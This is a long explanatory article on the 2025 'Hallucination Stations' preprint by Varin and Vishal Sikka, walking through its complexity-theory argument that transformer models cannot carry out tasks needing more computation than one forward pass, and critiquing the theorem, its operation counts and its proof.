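# The "Hallucination Stations" paper and its claim that language models have hard limits

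## What is the "Hallucination Stations" paper, and what does one need to know to read it?

*Hallucination Stations: On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* is a six-page paper by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025). They argue that a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot correctly carry out a task that takes more computation than the model performs. They also argue that a model cannot reliably check the answer to such a task, and that both limits apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no human help.

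The argument comes from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. To explain why language models make things up, researchers usually look at training, for example at gaps in the data or questions unlike any the model has seen. The Sikkas' explanation would apply even to a perfectly trained model, since it depends only on how much arithmetic the model does. They state the limit as a theorem and base its proof on a 1965 result about computing time.

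### Publication and authors

Sikka and Sikka first posted the paper on 10 July 2025, though news reports and blog posts often treat it as a 2026 study. It appeared on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers without waiting for peer review, and revised versions followed on 11 and 15 July. In a note on the arXiv record, they wrote "to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews". AAAI-26, a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and one of the field's big yearly meetings, took place in Singapore from 20 to 27 January 2026, according to dblp's *40th AAAI 2026*.

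*Hallucination Stations* probably did not appear at AAAI 2026, though the evidence is thin, so it is safest to call it a preprint. Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, lists the conference as AAAI 2026 but does not link to the proceedings, and no proceedings entry has turned up. The CSAuthors bibliography page *Vishal Sikka* lists the paper only as a July 2025 preprint, but this is weak evidence because the list stops before the conference. Stronger evidence comes from a reporter who covered the paper in early 2026 and described it as not peer reviewed.

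Varin Sikka is a student at Stanford University, and Vishal Sikka is his father. Vishal has a doctorate in AI from Stanford, where John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, headed his qualifying committee, according to *Vishal Sikka*, a profile by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. He then ran products and technology at the German software company SAP and later became chief executive of the Indian IT firm Infosys, its first who was not a founder. He now heads Vianai Systems, an AI company he founded in Palo Alto. He has published academic work only on the side. Before *Hallucination Stations*, the latest item on the CSAuthors list is a public conversation with the computing pioneer Alan Kay at a 2016 conference.

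In the paper's acknowledgements, the Sikkas thank Kay and John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford, for advice and criticism. Both men were on Vianai's board of advisers when the company launched in 2019, according to a Knowledge at Wharton interview from that time. In the interview, Vishal Sikka called the AI systems of the day powerful "perceptual engines" that had no idea what was happening in the world, so his doubts well predate the paper. Readers should know that he also has a commercial stake in these doubts, though this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. When the Sikkas discuss remedies, they cite Vianai's website among the efforts to supplement or constrain language models with more rigorous methods.

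### The headlines of January 2026

Hardly anyone noticed the paper for six months. Then Steven Levy wrote about it in Wired on 23 January 2026, during the week of the AAAI conference, and other outlets followed. Futurism published Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Gizmodo's headline was "AI Agents Are Poised to Hit A Mathematical Wall, Study Finds". The blogger Arnold (2026) was still repeating that headline in late March, in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*.

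Neither headline fits the paper. The Sikkas' limit applies only above a certain level of complexity, not to functional work in general. A model could succeed below that level without contradicting their argument, and they even write of the models' "obvious power and applicability in various domains". Landymore calls the level "pretty low", but that is Landymore's own gloss. The Sikkas give a formula in which the level rises with the length of the prompt and the size of the model. The limit, if it is real, has applied to every model of this type since the first one, so Gizmodo is also wrong to describe agents as "poised to hit" a wall. The Register's reporter kept closer to the paper, judging by Briefly's *Keep it simple, stupid*, a digest of the Register article that mentions incorrect responses above a certain complexity level.

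In fairness to the headline writers, the Sikkas use strong language themselves. Their theorem is that a model given too hard a task will "unavoidably hallucinate", and Vishal Sikka told Wired that there is "no way" agents "can be reliable". Landymore reports that he also agreed with the interviewer that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. He did grant that engineers can build components around a model that overcome its limits.

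### From tokens to text

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sikka and Sikka give the example of "walked", which splits into "walk" and "ed". Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. N is the number of tokens in the input. One of the prompts in the paper, a single sentence asking for a detailed explanation of renewable energy, has 17 tokens, so N = 17.

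The model represents each token as a list of d numbers. The model's designers choose d, which is often several thousand. At first, each list reflects only which token it is and where it sits in the text. The model then passes all N lists through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer adjusts the lists so that they carry more information about the context. In most current language models, these layers follow a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and which the paper's title refers to.

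The part of a transformer layer that matters most for the Sikkas' argument is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. Take the sentence "The river had flooded its bank". To interpret "bank", the model needs something from "river", and it gets it as follows:

1. From the list for each token, the model computes three further lists, known as the query, the key and the value, using numbers that it learned in training.
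2. It multiplies the query of "bank" by the key of "river", number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is a score for how relevant "river" is to "bank". It computes such a score for each of the other tokens as well.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and blends the value lists of all the tokens in those proportions. If "river" has a large weight, a lot of "river" goes into the new list for "bank", and later layers can tell this bank from the kind with cashiers.

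The model does this for every token, not only for "bank". Each token needs a score against each of the others, so N tokens need about N times N scores. A text of 17 tokens has 289 pairs and one of 34 has 1,156, so doubling the text quadruples the work. (In most chatbots a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, which roughly halves the count but doesn't change how fast it grows with N.) Some of the models that the Sikkas mention accept a million tokens, which makes a trillion pairs. Each score takes about d multiplications, which gives the paper's central expression, N² · d. A layer also does work on each token separately, but that work grows only in proportion to N, and the Sikkas leave it out of their formula.

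One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then uses the list for the last token to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and picks either the most likely token or a random one, with likelier tokens favoured. Each forward pass produces only one token. To write a whole answer, the model adds the new token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text, until it produces a marker that means "stop". An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 forward passes. N² · d describes the computation in one pass rather than a whole answer, and much of the dispute about the paper depends on that difference.

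### Counting steps with big-O

The Sikkas write the amount of computation as O(N² · d). This is big-O notation, which describes how fast the computation grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors.

Suppose a program needs 3n² + 100n steps for an input of size n. At n = 10, that is 1,300 steps, most of them from the second term. At n = 1,000, it is 3.1 million steps, only about 3 percent of them from the second term. When n is 100 or more, the second term is at most n², so the total is at most 4n². The program is therefore O(n²), which means that from some input size onward, the number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of n².

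Suppose a second program needs n³ steps. At n = 10 it takes 1,000 steps, fewer than the first program. At n = 1,000 it takes a billion, more than 300 times as many as the first. The cubic program always takes more steps once the input is large enough, but big-O alone does not specify how large that is, and for an input of one particular size the program with the worse big-O may well take fewer steps.

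Big-O is also an upper bound, and it usually describes a method rather than a problem. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes n − 1 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division, however large n is. So the slowness of one method doesn't show that the problem is hard. Showing that requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can solve the problem in fewer than a given number of steps. Such proofs exist for some simple problems. For instance, any method for finding the largest number in an unsorted list of n numbers must look at all of them, because one it skipped might be the largest. For most problems of practical interest, good lower bounds are very hard to prove.

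The notation in the paper holds one trap. The capital N is the length of the prompt in tokens, while the small n is the size of the task that the prompt describes. If a user lists 20 cities with the distances between them and asks for the shortest round trip, then n is 20. The table alone has 190 distances, each of which takes at least one token, so N is at least 190 and in practice several times that. (At the start of the paper the small n also stands for the size of the model's vocabulary, which has nothing to do with the task.)

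### Agents and hallucinations

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program puts the task into the prompt, along with a description of the available tools, such as a web search or a booking system. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly describes agents as language models with outside additions that let them interact with the external world. The uses the Sikkas have in mind include booking travel, filing taxes and managing industrial equipment.

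An agent's tools do their own computing. If an agent writes and runs a short program to multiply two tables of numbers, an ordinary processor does the multiplication outside the model. The Sikkas still apply the same limit to models and agents. They reason that any task for a model can easily be recast as a task for an agent, and that a task too complex for a model is also too complex for an agent.

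The paper also uses "hallucination" in more than one sense. The word usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. *Large Language Models*, following an earlier survey, defines it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source". The Sikkas begin with a similar definition, but by the end of the paper they count any response in which the model did not properly carry out the task, even if the response happens to be right.

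Suppose a user asks whether a certain route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. The model replies "yes" without having compared the alternatives, and the route is in fact the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count this answer as a hallucination, though most people would call it a lucky guess. Because their definition allows a correct answer to be a hallucination, nobody can refute the theorem just by giving models hard problems and marking the answers. A critic would have to show that the model did the required computation, or find a fault in the proof.

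## How does the paper argue that language models have a hard limit?

Sikka and Sikka first present the limit as an intuition about how much arithmetic a model does for each token. They then work through three examples and finally state a theorem.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

"Hallucination Stations" starts from the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) that self-attention requires, about N² · d. Sikka and Sikka take this figure from a 2023 paper by Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde and use it for the whole model. They acknowledge that a model also does other things, but argue that N² · d dominates "in a computational complexity sense". This is reasonable for very long texts, because the rest of the work grows more slowly as the text gets longer.

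"Hallucination Stations" also argues that the amount of computation doesn't depend on what the text is about. A forward pass is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. For two prompts of the same length, the numbers differ but the operations are the same. A standard model can't run extra layers when a question is hard.

The Sikkas checked this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with two prompts of 17 tokens each. One was the request for an explanation of renewable energy. The other was a puzzle, which asked for a number whose square equals "four times its double minus twelve". In symbols that is x² = 8x − 12, and both 2 and 6 solve it. The puzzle takes some algebra and the request takes only general knowledge, yet the model ran exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for each. (That total is far larger than N² · d would give, but what matters for this step is that it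 came out the same both times.)

The length of the prompt and the design of the model determine how many computational steps the model can take, regardless of how difficult the question is. The Sikkas then call it obvious that nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires.

Suppose, by comparison, that a clerk must give an answer after exactly 100 additions. The clerk can total 101 numbers. Given 1,000, the clerk has to leave most of them out, and any of those could change the total, so the answer can be right only by luck. More training or a better memory would not help.

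### Strings and matrices

The paper's first example is a listing task. A user gives the model a set of n tokens and asks for every string of k tokens they can form. Each of the k positions has n choices, so there are nᵏ strings. With the two tokens "a" and "b" and a length of 3, there are eight strings, from "aaa" to "bbb". With a length of 20 there are about a million, and with a length of 40 about a trillion.

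The prompt hardly gets longer as k grows, because "40" takes no more room than "20". Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and d is 3,000. Then N² · d is 1.2 million, and the number of strings exceeds that once k reaches 21. Of the paper's examples, this is the one where the task outgrows the budget fastest.

A reader might object that the model could write the strings one after another, with a new forward pass for every token. Sikka and Sikka reply that such a model is repeatedly picking the most likely next token, which "is not the same as carrying out the task". They also extend the example to "any variant", including asking how many such strings there are. That variant is a much weaker example than the original, because the answer is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

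The second example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them combines each row of the first with each column of the second. If the row is 1, 2, 3 and the column is 4, 5, 6, their entry in the result is 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 6, which is 32. When the first table has m rows and n columns and the second has n rows and p columns, the result has m · p entries. Each entry takes n multiplications, so the textbook method takes m · n · p in total. For two square tables with n rows each, that is n³ multiplications, which is a thousand when n is 10 and a billion when n is 1,000.

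According to the Sikkas, a model cannot carry out this method correctly once m, n and p all exceed the size of its vocabulary. They don't explain why vocabulary size should set the threshold, and it plays no part in the theorem that follows. The claim also concerns just one method, which they call "naive". The broader point is that the computation required grows with the cube of n, while the computation the model can do grows only with the square of the prompt's length.

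"Hallucination Stations" then lists other tasks that it classifies as taking cubic time or longer, to show that such tasks are common in practice. One is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. It takes each point in turn as a possible stopover and checks, for every pair, whether going through that point is shorter. With n points and about n² pairs, this takes about n³ checks, or a billion for a road map with 1,000 junctions. The list also includes some database operations and simulations of fluid flow. The most extreme example is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits.

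### Agents that check other agents

The third example concerns agents. Agents make payments and file legal documents, so their errors have consequences outside the conversation. Sikka and Sikka argue that having a second agent check the first one's work is not a safeguard that works in general, because "verification of a task is often harder than the task itself".

The paper's main example is the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest round trip through n cities. Suppose one agent proposes a route and another has to confirm that no shorter one exists. If the second agent has no faster method, it has to compare the route with all the others.

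Since a trip through n cities is a loop, you can fix the starting city and arrange the other n − 1 in any order. That gives (n − 1)! arrangements, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Each loop is counted twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different routes. That is 12 routes for 5 cities, 181,440 for 10, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20, which the Sikkas round to 10¹⁷. A computer that compared a billion routes a second would need almost two years to get through the routes for 20 cities.

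A model can perform far fewer operations than there are routes. If the list of distances takes up 1,000 tokens and d is 3,000, then N² · d is 3 billion, and there are about 20 million times as many routes.

In this illustration, Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker works "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". This excludes the methods people actually use on such problems, so 10¹⁷ reflects the computation needed to compare every route, which may be more than is needed to confirm that a route is the shortest.

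The Sikkas mention several other problems of this type, such as planning delivery routes, packing goods into as few containers as possible and scheduling airline crews. They consider checking hardware and software "especially pertinent" because writing and verifying software is among the most common uses of language models. One way to verify a design is to go through every state it can be in, but the number of states grows very quickly as the design gets larger. A circuit with 30 on-off switches has about a billion possible states, and each further switch doubles the number.

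The general argument involves two agents, A₁ and A₂. A₁ receives a problem that takes n³ steps or more, and A₂ has to check the solution. A₂ also runs on a language model, so its step budget has the same form, N² · d. Sikka and Sikka argue that a reliable check would generally take at least n³ steps too, so A₂ cannot provide one, and adding a third or fourth agent of the same kind would not help.

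### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. Given such a prompt, "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". (LLM stands for large language model.)

The theorem refers to n³ because the budget grows with the square of N. Since d is fixed for any given model, a cubic task eventually exceeds the budget. Suppose n is the number of junctions on a map and the prompt needs three tokens for each. Then N is 3n and the budget is 9n² · d. The task needs n³ steps, which exceeds the budget once n is above 9d. If d is 3,000, that means above 27,000 junctions. The theorem doesn't state a minimum size, but it makes most sense if read as implying one.

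The proof is two sentences long. In the first, Sikka and Sikka use the time hierarchy theorem, which computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem is about decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. According to the theorem, if one running time grows faster than another, as n² grows faster than n, there are decision problems that a computer can solve within the longer time but that no program can solve within the shorter one.

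Suppose all the programs that finish within the shorter time are in a numbered list, and consider a problem where the correct answer for input i is the opposite of program i's answer for that input. No program on the list can solve this problem, because each one gives the wrong answer for its own number. A program with enough extra time can solve it by running program i and reversing the result. Hartmanis and Stearns therefore showed that hard problems of this sort exist for every time limit, without having to study any practical problem.

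In the second sentence of the proof, the Sikkas apply this to language models. A model works within the time N² · d. Infinitely many tasks take longer, and the Sikkas count their own examples among them, so they conclude that models will not carry out those tasks correctly. This step is the most open to challenge, because the 1965 theorem shows that some problems need the extra time but does not show that matrix multiplication or any other everyday task is one of them.

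Sikka and Sikka add a corollary that people can give agents some tasks whose results no language model can correctly verify. They write that proving this only requires showing that many acts of verification take more than N² · d steps, and they refer back to the travelling salesperson and similar problems to show this.

### What the Sikkas say about ways around the limit

The paper's closing discussion makes the argument more directly, without complexity theory. Anyone who knows how many operations a particular model performs for a prompt of a certain length can write a prompt of that length asking for a computation of any kind that takes more operations. For Llama and a 17-token prompt, 200 billion operations would be enough. The model cannot carry out the computation in the pass that produces its next token, whatever it was trained on and however simple the individual operations are.

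The discussion is also worded more carefully, with "will in general respond incorrectly" in place of the theorem's "unavoidably" hallucinates. This allows for lucky guesses, which the Sikkas also count as hallucinations. They advise "extreme care" before applying language models where accuracy matters or the problem is not simple.

They also address the most obvious objection, that newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, do more computation before they answer. These models first write a long series of intermediate steps, and each token in those steps takes its own forward pass. Sikka and Sikka do not think this removes the limit. They describe their view as intuitive, promise a more rigorous analysis in later work, and give two reasons.

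One reason is that a reasoning model still produces each token with about N² · d operations, and a single step in its reasoning may need more. If one step of a plan is to multiply two matrices, breaking the problem into steps leaves the difficulty in that step.

The other reason is that reasoning models don't write nearly enough tokens. Even if a model could deal with a whole route in a single token, it would have to write 6 × 10¹⁶ tokens to cover every route through the 20 cities, which would take about 19 million years at 100 tokens a second. As support, the Sikkas cite an Apple study that found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

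"Hallucination Stations" concedes in its point about token budgets that the extra tokens provide real computation, and disputes only whether there are enough of them. There might well be enough for a task that needs ten or a hundred times the work of one pass.

Sikka and Sikka also concede that people are developing ways to mitigate the limits, including composite systems, in which a language model is only one of several components, and systems that combine a model with more rigorous methods. One of their references is AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems at the level of a gold medallist. Its language model suggests constructions, and a separate program uses strict logical rules to work out what follows from them. That program does its own computing, as an agent's tools do. Theorem 1 has no exception for agents with such tools, so it is hard to reconcile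 with these remedies.

### Why the argument appeals

The standard transformer does a fixed amount of work per token, as the paper assumes, and researchers who aren't trying to prove limits make the same observation. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, note that most language models spend the same computation on every token, although some tokens are much harder to predict than others. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so the standard design "hard-codes a uniform compute budget" (*Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, 2026). For example, the model uses the same stack of layers to predict the next word after "Once upon a", which is almost certain, and the next token after "4,817 times 9,263 is", which depends on a multiplication.

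Most of these researchers see the problem as waste, since easy tokens get more work than they need. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, Mohammed (2026) added small gates between the layers of a transformer, which could turn down a layer's contribution for any token, and trained it to copy or sort lists of ten items. On copying, the gates cut the layers' effective work by about 55 percent with no loss of accuracy. Sorting, the harder task, used more of the available work. The gates cut it by only about 23 percent, and accuracy fell from 99.2 to 98.8 percent. The models were tiny by current standards, with about 1.2 million learned numbers, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones.

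Moosa and colleagues built models that can run the same block of layers several times, with the number of repetitions set separately for each token. The models learned to use more repetitions on harder problems, but they still failed on inputs of sizes that were not in the training data. Extra computation was therefore not enough by itself to make them follow a general method.

Even these flexible designs can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. Mohammed's gates can reduce the work of a layer but cannot add layers, and Moosa and colleagues' models stop at a preset maximum number of repetitions. Sikka and Sikka are right that no single pass can complete a task that needs more steps than the pass contains.

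## How much computation does a language model spend on an answer?

The formula N² · d gives far too low a count for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model the Sikkas measured. The test prompts had 17 tokens and the model's d is 3,072, so the formula gives 17 × 17 × 3,072, or 887,808 operations. The Sikkas counted 109,243,372,873, about 123,000 times as many.

### Where the 109 billion operations come from

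Dividing the measured total by 17 gives about 6.43 billion operations per token. The model has 3.21 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), according to Meta's description, reproduced on the *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. So the model does almost exactly two operations per parameter for each token.

The reason is simple. Nearly all the parameters sit in large tables. To process a token, the model multiplies each number in a table by a number from the token's list and adds the product to a running sum, which makes one multiplication and one addition. *LLM Inference Costs*, an online guide to how these models run, gives the same rule of thumb: twice the number of parameters per token. (The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for any one token. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a model of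 that kind.)

Big-O notation ignores constant factors, so a large gap between N² · d and the true count isn't necessarily a mistake. But the Sikkas write that a model performs "approximately" N² · d operations, and for short prompts the formula also gets the growth wrong. Going from 17 tokens to 34 would roughly double the true count, while N² · d would quadruple. The Sikkas start from a fuller expression for self-attention, N² · d + N · d², and drop the second term because N is usually much larger than d. In their own test, however, N is 17 and d is 3,072.

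The quadratic part does take over eventually. For each pair of tokens, a layer needs about d multiplications and d additions to compute the score, and as many again to blend in the value list. That is 4d operations per pair in each layer. The settings on Hugging Face for a model built on Meta's list 28 layers, so each pair costs 4 × 3,072 × 28, or 344,064 operations. The two parts of the cost of one pass then compare as follows:

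| Tokens in the text | Applying the parameters | Comparing pairs of tokens | Share of work on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 9.9 × 10⁷ | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.4 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 5% |
| 18,700 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| 131,072 (the model's maximum) | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 88% |

The two parts are equal at roughly 19,000 tokens, about the length of several magazine features. This assumes that the software compares every token with every other. If it skips comparing each token with later ones, which a chatbot's model ignores anyway, the two parts are equal at about 37,000 tokens.

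The Sikkas give their measured figure as an example of N² · d, but it probably includes none of the pairwise work that N² · d describes. Applying the parameters to 17 tokens takes 109,227,540,480 operations, calculated from the sizes of the model's tables and its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. That leaves only about 16 million operations in the Sikkas' total, while the pairwise work should take 99 million, or about half that if the software skips the later tokens. Most likely their counting tool did not count the pairwise work, as some such tools do not, and the 16 million are minor operations such as rescaling the lists.

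The limit is much higher under the full count than under the paper's formula. For finding all the shortest paths on a map, the formula put the limit of a single pass at roughly 27,000 junctions. The full count puts it at about 3.1 million, which would take a prompt of more than 9 million tokens, far longer than this model can accept. In fact, no task of n³ operations can exceed the count for one pass in any prompt the model accepts, provided that n is smaller than N, as Theorem 1 requires. Exceeding it would take a prompt of about 360,000 tokens. Tasks that grow exponentially, such as listing strings, still exceed the count easily.

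This doesn't mean the model could find all those shortest paths in one pass. The operations run in a fixed order, and nearly all of them apply parameters trained to predict text. Working out 4,817 × 9,263 by hand takes 16 single-digit products and some additions. The model performs billions of operations for every token, but a model this small will often get the product wrong if it has to answer immediately. The operation count is an upper limit on what the model can do in one pass, and its actual ability may be far below that limit.

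### From one pass to a whole answer

A model is more likely to get 4,817 × 9,263 right if it writes out the working. It can write 4,817 × 3 = 14,451, then the products with 60, 200 and 9,000, and then add the four results to get 44,619,871. Each pass has to do only a small part of the calculation, because the model can read the earlier lines.

This is the main objection to the paper. N² · d, or any corrected version of it, covers only one pass, and an answer of T tokens takes T passes over a steadily longer text. In the Sikkas' own terms, the total is:

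N² · d + (N + 1)² · d + … + (N + T − 1)² · d

For a prompt of 17 tokens and an answer of 1,000, that is about 1.2 million times the cost of the first pass. This sum flatters the model, though, since most of it would be repeated work. The software that runs language models normally keeps the keys and values it has already computed, so after the first pass it processes only the newest token. If P is the number of parameters and L the number of layers, the total for the prompt and the answer together is then about:

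2P(N + T) + 2Ld(N + T)²

The first term counts the operations for applying the parameters, and the second counts those for comparing pairs of tokens. The second term has a 2 where the count for a single pass had a 4, because each token is now compared only with the ones before it. For Llama, the 17-token prompt and the 1,000-token answer take 6.7 trillion operations in total, which is about 61 times as many as the first pass and a fairer figure than 1.2 million.

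Either way, the total depends on T, and the length of the prompt doesn't determine T. One of the two prompts that the Sikkas tested asks for an explanation of renewable energy, which might run to 500 tokens. The other is a puzzle that the model could answer with the single token "2". The easy request would then get almost 30 times as much computation as the hard one. If the model wrote a page of algebra before answering the puzzle, the hard request could get more. The measurement of equal work for both prompts holds only up to the first token of the answer.

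The paper's wording may have made this unclear. The Sikkas write that self-attention takes O(N² · d) time "to produce the resulting sequence". In transformer research, that sequence is the set of N updated lists that a layer produces, but a reader could easily mistake it for the text of the reply. Elsewhere, the Sikkas correctly describe each output token as the result of its own N² · d calculation, but they still compare the whole task with only one such calculation.

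Hillel Wayne, a software consultant and writer, made the objection in a comment on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, by comparing a language model to a computer's processor. A processor does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, but it can sort a long list by running for many cycles. By the Sikkas' reasoning, it couldn't, because sorting takes more work than fits into one cycle. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million comparisons, which a processor running at three billion cycles a second can finish in well under a second.

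A language model can sort in a similar way. It writes the smallest number in the list, then the smallest of those left, and so on. Each pass searches the list once to find one number, and the text so far shows which numbers the model has already used.

Wayne also writes that, with enough predictions, a model can eventually solve any decidable problem, meaning one that some program can always settle in a finite time, but this overstates what actual models can do. A processor carries out its instructions exactly and has a separate memory to write to. A model must learn the right procedure in training and then follow it for thousands of passes without error. Its only working memory is the text, which has a maximum length. Theorists have proved that written steps extend what a transformer can compute, but their proofs assume suitable parameters, which training may not find. The comparison with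 a processor still shows that an answer produced over many passes isn't bound by the limit on the computation in one pass.

### Listing strings, one token at a time

The string-listing task, the Sikkas' first example, needs far less computation than Llama performs over all its passes. With the two tokens "a" and "b" and a length of k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, or 10,240 tokens without separators. To get from one string to the next, change the last "a" to "b" and every "b" after it to "a". For instance, "abaaa" follows "aabbb". A program needs only a few operations per token for this, while Llama would perform about 8 billion per token, or some 84 trillion for the whole list. The model might still lose its place halfway through, but not because it had too little computation.

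With a 20-token prompt, the task exceeded the paper's formula at k = 21, where the list has about 2 million strings and 44 million tokens. The kind of work doesn't change at that length, since each token still follows from the previous string by the same easy rule. The Sikkas compare the size of the entire list with the computation for its first token.

At k = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, or 44 trillion tokens. That is nearly five times the up to 9 trillion tokens that Meta used to train the Llama 3.2 models. A language model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years to finish the list. The length of the list is the difficulty, and it affects people and ordinary programs too. A person writing one letter a second would need 1.4 million years. An ordinary program writing a billion letters a second could finish in about 12 hours and fill 44 terabytes, but at k = 60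 it would need more than 2,000 years.

### How long an answer can be

The best reply on the Sikkas' side is that no model can write forever. Its developer sets a maximum length for the answer, and the prompt and answer together must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can work with at once. The Sikkas make a version of this point when they mention the token budgets of reasoning models.

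These budgets are now large. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for Claude Fable 5.2, the model the company recommends for the most demanding work. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and the same maximum output for that model. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists a window of up to 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 64,000. Google then raised the output limit to 1 million tokens with Gemini 4 Argon, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

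The new limit is a little less generous than it sounds, because the prompt, the model's thinking and its answer all share one window of about 1 million tokens, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. A long prompt or a long chain of thought therefore leaves less room for the answer.

The table below compares these limits with those of an older Claude model. The last column gives the largest k for which the model could list every string of two tokens in one answer, with one separator after each string and no tokens used for thinking.

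| Model | Context window | Maximum output | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 32,000 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 million | 64,000 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | 128,000 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 1 million | about 1 million, shared with the prompt | 15 |

From the first row to the last, the maximum output grows about 33-fold, but k rises by only four. This supports the Sikkas' view of exponential tasks, since even very large increases in the budget help little. Comparing every route through 20 cities is another example. If Llama filled its window of 131,072 tokens, it would perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, some 35,000 times as many as for the 17-token prompt but still fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

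The same token budgets cover larger inputs for the cubic tasks named in the theorem. If a model has to write one token for every step, 128,000 tokens are enough for n = 50, which takes 125,000 steps, and a million tokens are just enough for n = 100. A road map with 1,000 junctions takes a billion steps, so it would need around a thousand answers of a million tokens each. A model would need fewer tokens if it could do several steps in one pass, and many more if it had to explain each step in words.

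However, these limits apply to a single answer, and an agent can produce many. The program that runs the agent can restart the model with a fresh context window and any notes saved from the last run. To continue the list of strings, the model needs only the last string. A model with a maximum output of 128,000 tokens could therefore list all strings of length 20, about 22 million tokens with separators, in 173 answers. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so the list would cost about $1,100 if the model made no mistakes. At the same price, strings of length 30 would cost about $1.7 million, and strings of length 40 about $2.3 billion.

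## Does the paper's theorem follow from its proof?

The theorem doesn't follow from its proof, even if one accepts the paper's budget of only N² · d operations for a model's whole answer. A model with that budget would fail at every task that needs more operations, which nobody disputes. But Sikka and Sikka also have to show that matrix multiplication, route planning and their other everyday examples need more. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which doesn't show this.

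### What the time hierarchy theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on strips of tape. Let n be the length of the input in symbols, and let f(n) be a time limit that a machine can keep track of without exceeding it, such as n², n³ or 2ⁿ. In the theorem's modern form, there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine solves in O(f(n) · log f(n)) steps, but that no machine solves in a time that grows more slowly than f(n).

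The proof constructs a program D whose answer differs from that of every faster program on some input. D receives the text of a program M, runs M on that text for up to f(n) steps and reverses M's answer, or answers "no" if M hasn't finished. Any M whose running time grows more slowly than f(n) finishes within that limit, so M and D give different answers on M's text, and M doesn't solve D's problem. If M is only fast enough on long inputs, one can pad its text with meaningless symbols until it is long enough. D needs somewhat more than f(n) steps because it also has to look up M's instructions and keep count, and the logarithm comes from this extra work.

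Sikka and Sikka state the time hierarchy theorem for any two time limits where one grows faster than the other, but they leave out a logarithmic factor. The longer limit must outgrow the shorter one multiplied by its logarithm, so the theorem does not separate n² from n² · log log n, for example. Hartmanis and Stearns's original version required the longer limit to outgrow the square of the shorter one, which didn't cover n³ against n² or the Sikkas' own example of n² against n. Stearns and Fred Hennie narrowed the gap to a logarithmic factor in 1966. The omission does no harm here, because n³ exceeds n² by a factor of n, which outgrows any logarithm.

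More seriously, the theorem is only about D's problem, which is whether a program rejects its own text in time, and nobody needs an agent to answer that. To show that a practical problem is also hard, one has to prove that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for a problem like D's. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein published such a proof in 1981 for chess on an n × n board, where working out which side can force a win takes exponential time.

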